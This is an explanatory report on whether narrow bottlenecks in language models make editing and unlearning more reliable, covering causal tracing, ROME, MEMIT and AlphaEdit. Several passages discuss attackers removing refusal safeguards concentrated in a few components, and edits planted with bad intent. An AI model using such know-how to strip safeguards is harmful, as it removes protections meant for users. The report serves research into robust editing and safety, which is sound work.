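# Do Narrow Bottlenecks in Language Models Make Editing and Unlearning More Reliable?

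## What a bottleneck is and how an intervention is judged

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a prediction. Developers often want to change one thing about a trained model and leave the rest alone. They may want to correct an outdated fact, remove somebody's phone number, or make the answers more cautious. Retraining from scratch on better data would usually cost far too much, so researchers have developed cheaper interventions. *Model editing* changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a specific fact. *Unlearning* removes specified knowledge or abilities from a trained model. *Steering* leaves the weights alone and alters the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs.

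Editing a model or making it unlearn something should be easier if the thing to change sits in one place. Some computations in language models seem to depend on a small part of the model, such as one layer, a few attention heads, or a single direction in the activations. That part is a *bottleneck* if the computation must pass through it to affect the output. A known bottleneck gives engineers a small target, but it also gives one to attackers who want to remove a safeguard. It may also be used in other computations that the engineers want to keep. Whether bottlenecks make changes more reliable depends a good deal on what "narrow" and "reliable" mean, and defining those terms requires some description of a model's internal structure.

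### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. Every position starts with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its token. The vector then goes through a stack of *layers* (GPT-3 has 96). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

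Each layer has two parts, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for both. One part is a set of *attention heads* that run in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model predicts the next word at "of", so some head has to bring information about the tower forward to that position.

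The other part is the *MLP layer*, or feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the layer's *neurons*. One common interpretation treats the layer as a memory of key-value pairs. In this interpretation, each neuron has a key in the first matrix, which responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and a value in the second matrix, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the key responded. For example, a neuron whose key responds to the Eiffel Tower might have a value that makes "Paris" a more likely output. Real neurons rarely fit this description so neatly, but it explains why so much editing work targets MLP layers.

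What matters most for bottlenecks is how the parts connect. In simplified form, with x for the vector at one position as it enters a layer:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + (output of the MLP layer)

The "x +" is a *skip connection*, which means each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

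Layer 20 can therefore use what layer 3 wrote even if layers 4 to 19 do nothing with it. More generally, Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that any component's output can influence any component downstream, because contributions add. With two blocks in a row, information has four possible routes, since it can go through or skip each block. A 32-layer model has 64 blocks (an attention block and an MLP block in each layer), so it has 2^64 routes from the start of the stream to the end. The final scores are also a sum, with one term for the original token vector, one for each head and one for each MLP layer.

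So nothing in the wiring makes any single layer a bottleneck. If a computation has one, that is because training happened to leave the only working copy in a few components, and somebody has to show it by experiment for that particular computation. (Elhage and colleagues use the phrase "bottleneck activations" for something else. They mean the residual stream itself, which has far fewer dimensions than the neurons communicating through it. Everything passes through the full stream, so it is no small target.)

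Researchers usually run such experiments by *ablation*, which means setting chosen activations to zero to see what changes. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) call a group of neurons *necessary* for a prediction when ablating the group substantially changes the model's next-token probabilities. They call it *sufficient*, within the layers it spans, when ablating the other MLP neurons in those layers leaves the probabilities largely unchanged. The sufficiency test also leaves intact a handful of neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts. A bottleneck has to be necessary. Sufficiency isn't enough, because other neurons can sometimes support the same prediction, in which case ablating the group has little effect.

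Ablating components one at a time can miss this. Shilov and colleagues describe an arrangement they call redundant voting, in which removing any one neuron has almost no effect but removing several at once has a large one. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks whether, when altering one group of neurons changes an answer, altering a different group with no neurons in common could have produced the same change. If so, the first group is part of an explanation of the answer but not the only place to intervene.

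### Concentration, localization and entanglement

People who say that a model stores something "in one place" may be making up to three claims.

*Concentration* is how few components carry a computation, whether or not anyone knows which ones. The count depends on the unit. For example, a computation carried by six neurons, one in each of six layers, is highly concentrated when counted in neurons, but an edit confined to a single layer would reach only one of the six.

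*Localization* is finding which components carry a computation or store a piece of knowledge. A well-known method is causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt, restores one internal state at a time and measures how far each restoration brings back the right answer. Localization can fail even when the computation or knowledge really is concentrated in a few components, and failures are hard to detect because nobody knows the true location in an ordinary model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* (2026) that checking one localization method against the output of another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree.

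*Entanglement* is the extent to which the knowledge to be removed shares structure with the knowledge to be kept. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, count representations, processing pathways and parameters as structure.

Li and Subramani have a measure that comes close to that looser question. They study *circuits*, small sets of components responsible for a behaviour. For a task A, they record how many points of accuracy the model loses on A when they ablate A's own circuit, then subtract the average loss on A when they ablate the circuits of other tasks. Suppose the model loses 40 points on addition without the addition circuit, and an average of 38 without the circuits for other tasks. The difference is only 2 points, so the addition circuit matters for addition mainly because it contains components that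 matter for every task. Deleting it would be a poor way to remove addition alone.

The three properties can occur in almost any combination. One MLP layer might hold the only copy of a fact, but no one may have identified that layer, and it might also hold half of the model's knowledge of geography. A developer might instead train a model so that all its knowledge of some subject goes into thousands of neurons scattered over every layer, keep a list of those neurons, and reserve them for that subject. That knowledge would be easy to delete even though it is not concentrated.

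### Four tests of a reliable change

In the literature on editing, "reliability" has a narrow technical meaning. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the usual definitions. An edit specifies a prompt x, the model's current answer y and the desired answer a. The edit has "reliability" if the model now answers x with a, "generalizability" if it also answers a to prompts that mean the same as x, and "locality" if its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. This report uses "reliable" more broadly, to mean that an intervention passes all four tests below.

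| Test | Editing | Unlearning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes effect | The edited prompt gets the new answer | Prompts about the target no longer get the old answers | Responses show the target concept or behaviour |
| It carries over | Paraphrases get the new answer too | Paraphrases and other question formats fail too | It works on other kinds of prompt, including other languages |
| It spares the rest | Neighbouring facts stay as they were | Performance on material to be kept holds up | Fluency, general ability and safety behaviour hold up |
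| It survives fine-tuning | The edit is still in place afterwards | The knowledge does not come back quickly | The same change to activations still works on the fine-tuned model |

For unlearning, the first and third tests need two datasets. The *forget set* holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* holds the data on which the model must still perform well. For steering, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how clearly responses express the target concept, then checks for side effects on language quality, tasks such as mathematics, and safety. The paper mentions entangled concepts as one possible cause.

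The second test detects changes that only affect a particular wording. If a model no longer answers "Where was she born?" but picks the right city from a list of four, it still contains the knowledge, and the change has removed only one way of retrieving it.

The fourth test, whether an intervention survives further training, usually gets too little attention. Developers routinely *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to fit it to a new task. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) measure the effect on edits with an "edit flip ratio", the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. If 90 edits worked before and 9 of those fail afterwards, the ratio is 10%. They also note that durability can be harmful, since an edit that survives fine-tuning may be one that somebody planted with bad intent. For unlearning,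 the corresponding check is a *relearning test*, which measures how fast the removed knowledge returns when the evaluator briefly fine-tunes the model. A quick return suggests that the method hid the knowledge without erasing it, a distinction that Boglioni and colleagues stress. Steering changes no weights, so fine-tuning can't overwrite it, but fine-tuning can still shift the activations that the intervention was designed for.

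Applying an intervention more strongly tends to improve the result on the first test and worsen the result on the third. A comparison at one arbitrary setting is therefore weak evidence, since a method can look precise simply because its user applied it gently. Wybitul and colleagues address this by comparing the damage to retained knowledge at a fixed amount of forgetting, and Yang and colleagues by running each adjustable steering method over a range of strengths.

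### One site or three

Concentrating a capability in one place can make it easier to remove reliably. Suppose a model's recall of a dangerous recipe depends on a single site, and an intervention disables that site, and so removes the recall, with probability 0.9. Now suppose the model has three redundant sites, each sufficient for recall, and the intervention disables each one independently with probability 0.9. Removal then requires disabling all three, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

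Suppose instead that the function is a safeguard, such as refusing to give out the recipe, and that an attacker carries out the intervention. If the attacker has a 0.9 probability of disabling each site, the safeguard survives with probability 0.1 when it has one site and 1 − 0.729 = 0.271 when it has three. With n redundant sites and a probability p of disabling each, removal succeeds with probability p^n and a safeguard survives with probability 1 − p^n. Concentrating a function in fewer sites therefore raises an engineer's chance of removing a capability and lowers a safeguard's chance of surviving by the same amount. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues for redundancy in safeguards on these grounds. But a little redundancy doesn't help much against a strong attacker. At p = 0.9, a safeguard needs 22 sites to have a 90% chance of surviving.

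The result depends heavily on each site being sufficient alone. If the function needs any two of its three sites, an intervention breaks it by disabling at least two, which happens with probability 0.972. If it needs all three, disabling any one is enough, and the probability rises to 0.999. Spreading a function across sites without duplicating it therefore makes it easier to break than keeping it at a single site.

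Independence is a strong assumption too. If all three sites write the same direction into the residual stream, one intervention on that direction may disable all three, which would bring the probability of removal back up to 0.9. Later layers also sometimes compensate for a missing component, which makes removal less likely.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows where all the sites are. If the engineer finds only two of the three, the model will still recall the recipe, even if the engineer disables those two perfectly.

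The calculation so far ignores entanglement. Suppose that disabling the single site has a 0.2 probability of damaging an unrelated ability, because other computations use that site, while the three redundant sites serve no other purpose. The chance of removing the recipe without harming anything else is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the single site and 0.729 for the three, so the concentrated function is very slightly harder to remove cleanly.

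These numbers are invented, and real models could fall on either side, but they show why a successful edit at a narrow site is hard to interpret. The edit may have worked because few components carried the fact, because someone had found the right components, or because little else depended on them. A developer would respond differently to each explanation, by making computations narrower, getting better at finding them, or keeping them separate from everything else. The question for the cases is which of these three properties determines whether an intervention succeeds.

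## Editing facts at a few middle layers

The best-known attempt to use a bottleneck for editing concerns simple facts about people, places and things. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where a language model recalls such a fact, then changed the fact by rewriting one matrix there. They called the search *causal tracing* and the rewriting method *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing). A family of "locate-then-edit" methods followed this pattern, and the problems later found with them are a fairly good test of how well editing at one narrow site can work.

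### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right next word is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses track of which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
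3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite one vector, at one token position and one layer, with its saved value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

With P(o) for the probability of the right answer, the method compares two differences:

total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

indirect effect of a state = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, already got right. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there, but the effect at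 the earlier site was a new finding.

A restored vector contains everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream at that position, so this result doesn't show which component produced the effect. The researchers therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring one MLP layer's output generally had almost no effect. They had to restore ten consecutive layers together to get a clear effect, which peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention at the same token. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so tracing located the effect at a single token but across a fairly broad range of layers.

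Restoration also tests only whether a state is enough to bring an answer back, but a bottleneck has to be necessary. In an experiment that comes closer to testing necessity, the researchers froze the MLP layers at the last subject token in their corrupted state and then restored vectors as before. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, so their information had been reaching the answer through the MLP layers above them. Vectors higher up kept most of their effect. Freezing the attention layers produced no such change.

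Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers read a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of that subject to the residual stream. They suggested that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. This conjecture is about where an editor can write a fact, so it could be true even if the model itself stores the fact across many layers.

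GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, gave similar traces, though attention in the first few layers mattered more. The traces varied a good deal from fact to fact. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi", and the last token of the name hardly mattered. For some low-confidence answers, no run of MLP layers at the tokens of the subject's name made much difference.

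### ROME and the algebra of one edit

ROME changes W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. The vector of neuron activations that enters W is the key k, and the output Wk is the value. In this view, a key is a pattern of activations rather than a single neuron, so many key-value pairs share the same weights in W.

Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer learned during training, and the columns of V their values. Suppose training found the W that makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible. Ordinary least squares then gives WC = VK^T, where C = KK^T. An editor wants a new matrix W' that sends one chosen key k exactly to a new value v and otherwise disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. This is least squares with a constraint, and a Lagrange multiplier L (a vector) turns the condition into

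W'C = VK^T + Lk^T

Subtracting the first equation leaves (W' − W)C = Lk^T, and therefore

W' = W + L(C^-1 k)^T

Putting this into W'k = v fixes the multiplier:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C^-1 k)^T k)

The change is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name. Nobody has the list of keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text.

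A small example shows what C does. Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that every key is its own value, and let C = diag(4, 1), which means that ordinary text uses the first coordinate more heavily than the second. The edit should send k = (1, 1) to v = (3, 1). Then:

- C^-1 k = (0.25, 1), and (C^-1 k)^T k = 1.25
- v − Wk = (2, 0), so L = (1.6, 0)
- W' has rows (1.4, 1.6) and (0, 1)

The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 1), as required, but it also changes the outputs for other keys. The output for the common key (1, 0) shifts by 0.4, to (1.4, 0), while the output for the rare key (0, 1) shifts by 1.6. The output for (4, −1) doesn't change, because 4 × 0.4 − 1.6 = 0. The formula puts most of the damage on the direction that ordinary text uses less. Weighted by C, the squared damage is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. An update that ignored C would shift the outputs for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 1,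 making the weighted total 5.

In general, an edit at key k changes the matrix's output for another key q by L times k^T C^-1 q. The number k^T C^-1 q measures how entangled two facts in the same matrix are. The edit also changes the other fact if this number is large, but leaves it intact if the number is zero. Confining an edit to one layer does not make this number small.

For a real edit, the researchers compute k by averaging the layer's activations at the last subject token over several texts with random openings. They use gradient descent to find v, an output of that layer that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. In GPT-2 XL they edited layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect in the traces, though *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later reported surprising differences between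 the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where edits work.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built *CounterFact*, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to which a model initially assigns a low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbours, in this case other organisations based in Ankara. The edit counts as a success if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", and a neighbour counts as unharmed if "Ankara" is still more probable than "Glasgow". Both tests compare only these two words, so the model can pass them even if it would write something else.

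By that standard, ROME's 2022 scores were excellent. With one edit at a time on GPT-J, it succeeded on 99.9% of edited prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases, and the model got 78.9% of neighbour prompts right, compared with 83.0% before editing. Plain fine-tuning of a single MLP layer did about as well on edited prompts and paraphrases, but the model then got only 10.3% of neighbour prompts right. Both methods changed one layer, so narrowness can't explain this difference. However, ROME's edits worked in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark.

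### MEMIT and the need for more layers

ROME handles one fact per update. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called *MEMIT*. They dropped the demand that each new key must map exactly to its new value, and instead minimised the sum of the errors on old pairs and new ones. Let K1 hold the new keys, V1 their intended values, and R = V1 − WK1 the amount by which the current matrix misses them. The best change to W is then

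Δ = RK1^T (C + K1K1^T)^-1

Here C is the average of kk^T over ordinary text times a weight λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old pairs count.

With a single new fact, MEMIT's update is a weaker version of ROME's, so it changes the edited fact less but also disturbs other facts less. In the example above, with C still diag(4, 1), it is ROME's update multiplied by 1.25/2.25, or 5/9. The first coordinate of the output for (1, 1) rises from 1 to 2.11 instead of 3, while the shifts in the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) fall to 0.22 and 0.89.

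MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8, where freezing the MLP layers had reduced the tracing effect most. For each fact, they find a target vector for the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. They edit layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, run the model again, edit layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and continue through layer 8, which closes the rest. If every edit has its intended effect, each layer closes a sixth of the original gap.

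After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on edited prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbours. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2%. Every CounterFact test compares two probabilities, so a model without the relevant knowledge would score about 50% on each, and the model edited with ROME had probably lost that knowledge. ROME performed well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. With very few edits, it generalised better than MEMIT but scored slightly lower on neighbours.

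This comparison doesn't establish that one layer was too narrow for 10,000 facts, because ROME also made its edits one after another and fitted each one exactly. Meng and colleagues provide better evidence in two other experiments. In the first, they varied the number of layers that MEMIT edits within the critical range, and editing more layers improved all three scores. Editing late MLP layers worked considerably worse, so the location mattered as well. In the second, they fine-tuned a single layer on all 10,000 facts. The model scored 99.4% on the edited prompts, so one layer can hold that many new answers, but it got only 46.9% of neighbour prompts right and could no longer write normal text.

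Edits to a single layer therefore seem to start disturbing unrelated facts long before the layer runs out of capacity. Spreading an edit over several layers can reduce this disturbance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an edit carried by one layer disturbs an unrelated fact by 0.3, and that when six layers each carry a sixth of the edit, each disturbs that fact by 0.05. If the six disturbances all point the same way in the residual stream, they add up to 0.3 and spreading gains nothing. If they point in unrelated directions, their sum has a typical length of 0.05 × √6, or about 0.12. In that case, a developer with many facts to change would prefer to spread the edits over somewhat more layers.

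### Many edits in a row

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch. Developers who correct mistakes as they find them have to edit a model repeatedly, which has proved much harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. With both methods, scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily as edits accumulated, and eventually the model broke down. ROME was also more prone than MEMIT to "disabling edits", single edits that broke the model.

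The sudden collapses were largely due to a programming error. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced them to code that used two versions of the key vector in different parts of the update, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributed them to a mismatch between keys computed with and without random opening text. Such a mismatch can shrink the denominator in the update formula, which makes the update too large. In the worked example, the denominator is (0.25, 1) · (1, 1) = 1.25. If the code took the last vector from a different version of the key, say (3.6, −0.8), the denominator would be 0.1 and the update more than twelve times too large. *Rebuilding ROME* used the same version throughout, which shrank the update in these cases by orders of magnitude.

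The repair stopped edits from breaking the model, but the hardest edits still didn't work well. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* tested a corrected version on the facts that had broken GPT-2 XL. It succeeded on every edited prompt when the test prompt also began with random text, but on only 17% of paraphrases. The repair doesn't address the gradual decline either, because that comes from many small shifts adding up.

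### AlphaEdit and its guarantee

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to stop the shifts altogether. Their idea is to allow changes only in directions that no protected key uses. If K0 holds the keys to protect, they build a projection matrix P with PK0 = 0 and apply ΔP in place of Δ. Then

(W + ΔP)K0 = WK0

and the layer's output for every protected key stays exactly as it was, however large the edit. The set of permitted directions is the *null space* of K0.

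Suppose that C in the worked example were diag(4, 0), so that no old key used the second coordinate. P would then be diag(0, 1). If we leave out a small stabilising term, the edit would give W' the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), which sends (1, 1) to (3, 1) and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. With diag(4, 1), however, old keys use both coordinates, so no direction is free and a strict projection would block every edit.

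Real models are like the second case. Fang and colleagues noted that the relevant eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice, and treated every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free, so the guarantee is only approximate. Even so, after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edited prompts, against 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME, two older methods. The model also kept its general abilities through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while the older methods had brought them close to zero by 2,000. With AlphaEdit, accuracy on neighbouring facts still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, presumably because their keys overlap with the directions that the projection leaves open.

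Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured the leak directly, as the size of the change in the layer's outputs for the protected keys. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 the leak grew steadily, and it often exceeded MEMIT's. The toy example suggests how that can happen. If an editor treats the smaller entry of diag(4, 1) as zero, the edit shifts (1, 0) by nothing and (0, 1) by 2. The weighted squared damage is 4, more than the 3.2 of plain ROME, because the projection puts the whole burden on a direction that old keys do use. (The real threshold is far smaller than this, so each leak is tiny, but thousands of them add up.)

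Liu and colleagues also explained why it helps to count previous edits among the protected keys, as the fuller version of AlphaEdit does. This protects the earlier edits and also preserves general ability. They proved that it makes the total change to the weights smaller, assuming that successive edits don't oppose each other. Their own method restores the penalty for disturbing old keys and recomputes the projection periodically. They report that it still works after 10,000 edits, by which point existing editors have typically ruined the model. Other recent methods, such as EvoEdit (described in *FedAlphaEdit*, 2026), also let the null space change as edits arrive.

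Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently tested AlphaEdit in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued past that number. The table compares their GPT-J results with the earlier ones, and each cell gives the percentage of CounterFact tests passed.

| Edits to GPT-J | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
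| ROME, one edit at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME, 10,000 in a row | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 in batches of 100 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 cumulative | 48.3 | 48.9 | 51.4 | Suresh and Hariharan |
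| AlphaEdit, 10,000 cumulative | 97.8 | 89.7 | 62.2 | Suresh and Hariharan |

At 5,000 edits, all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested this far scored close to 50% on every measure. GPT-J's recovery by 10,000 edits is strange, and they don't settle whether it is real or an artefact of the evaluation, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact point of collapse. There is better evidence that models deteriorate as edits accumulate. In their tests, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) also made 10,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 3, and found that the dominant directions of the edited matrix had rotated far from their original positions as general abilities collapsed.

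Edits unrelated to refusal also damaged Llama 3's safeguards. Suresh and Hariharan ran XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that sound alarming. Llama 3's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

The method's success also depends on details of the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5, with 99.8% success on edited prompts, but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the assumption that a change in the matrix reaches the stream unaltered. They are less sure why the method failed on Phi-3, which merges some of its weight matrices.

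### Edits under realistic use

Nearly all the scores so far come from comparing probabilities. Results have been much worse when edits are judged by what the model writes, which is what users read. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and then asked the questions in the ordinary way. Success averaged 38.5% across six editing methods on Llama 2, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation.

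Most of the gap came from two practices in the usual evaluation. One is *teacher forcing*, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while it predicts the later ones. Suppose the question is who Grete Stern married and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Even if the model would have started with the wrong name, it is given "Horacio" and gets credit for predicting "Coppola" next. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any false or repetitive text the model would have written after that.

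The average of 38.5% somewhat understates how well locate-then-edit methods performed. ROME, in a version with the key-vector fix, reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while two newer methods that keep new facts in added modules reached only 21.6% and 1.2%. But a form of plain fine-tuning reached 61.1%, so on this test careful localization gave no advantage in getting an edit to take effect. When Yang and colleagues rephrased the questions, ROME's success fell to 41.1%. When they made 1,000 edits in succession, average success across methods dropped to about 10%.

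Later work supports this. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that editing methods often look good under teacher forcing but degrade badly without it, so it uses free generation as its main test. Suresh and Hariharan found that models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, even though all the probability scores were fine. They couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

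*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests whether an edited model has learned the new fact at all, by adding negation to either the edit or the question. If an edit teaches a model that somebody speaks English, the model shouldn't answer "English" when asked which language that person doesn't speak. The paper concludes from such tests that most of the apparent success of current editors comes from shortcuts that tie the subject to the target word. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) raises the related worry that the standard tests never check whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

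ROME's way of choosing v, the new output for the edited layer, gives some reason to think that a successful edit often hasn't replaced the only copy of a fact. ROME searches for v with every other layer in place, including any that still write the old answer into the residual stream. The search stops when the edited layer's output is strong enough to outweigh theirs, and ROME does nothing to remove what they contribute. An edit at one middle layer can therefore succeed on the edited prompt even if that layer never held the only copy of the fact.

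## Testing whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit

If an edit can succeed at a layer that never held the only copy of a fact, knowing where the model stores the fact may not help in choosing which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had compared causal tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing is a good guide to where to edit, a fact it places around layer 5 should be best edited near layer 5, and a fact it places around layer 17 should be best edited near layer 17.

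### The comparison for 652 facts

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9 (which Meng and colleagues number 3 to 8), the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3, and others in layers 16 to 20.

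They then ran ROME on each fact at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. To compare facts fairly, they rescaled the usual measures of success. With p for the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go. If an edit takes "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects, where the probability of the new answer shouldn't move:

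neighbourhood score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest possible change. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.28 when it could have risen by 0.90, the score is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.80.

To measure the tracing effect, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time and took the largest effect over all tokens. They divided it by the drop in probability that the noise had caused, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

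The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. It would have been clearly positive if tracing were a good guide to which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions, in which the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

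The 94.7% is not very informative, because "choice of layer" mostly means whether the edit was at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except layer 28. The regression errors imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly what one would get if edits scored 98% at the other eight layers and zero at layer 28. That left little other variation for tracing to explain. The failure at layer 28 probably has nothing to do with where the model stores the fact. ROME writes the new answer at the last token of the subject, and after the final layer no attention head remains to carry it to the end of the prompt.

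Paraphrase scores are a better test because they varied more for reasons other than layer choice. Layer choice explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For the average of all three scores, adding it raised the share from 62.0% to 62.9%. Tracing therefore added very little, even where scores varied a good deal.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset made of ordinary questions, and when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero. The check most relevant to bottlenecks used the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, for which an editor would most expect the choice of layer to matter. For each of these facts, no more than three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak's effect. Tracing still raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

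### Four editing problems closer to tracing

One could object that injecting a false answer has little in common with tracing, which restores a true answer after noise has hidden the subject. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing problems. The table illustrates these with their example, that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. They tried four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT on five layers, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance among these methods when the tracing effect is added to the choice of layer as a predictor.

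| Editing problem | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

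The results for erasure and amplification are perhaps the most surprising, since these edits act on the stored fact itself.

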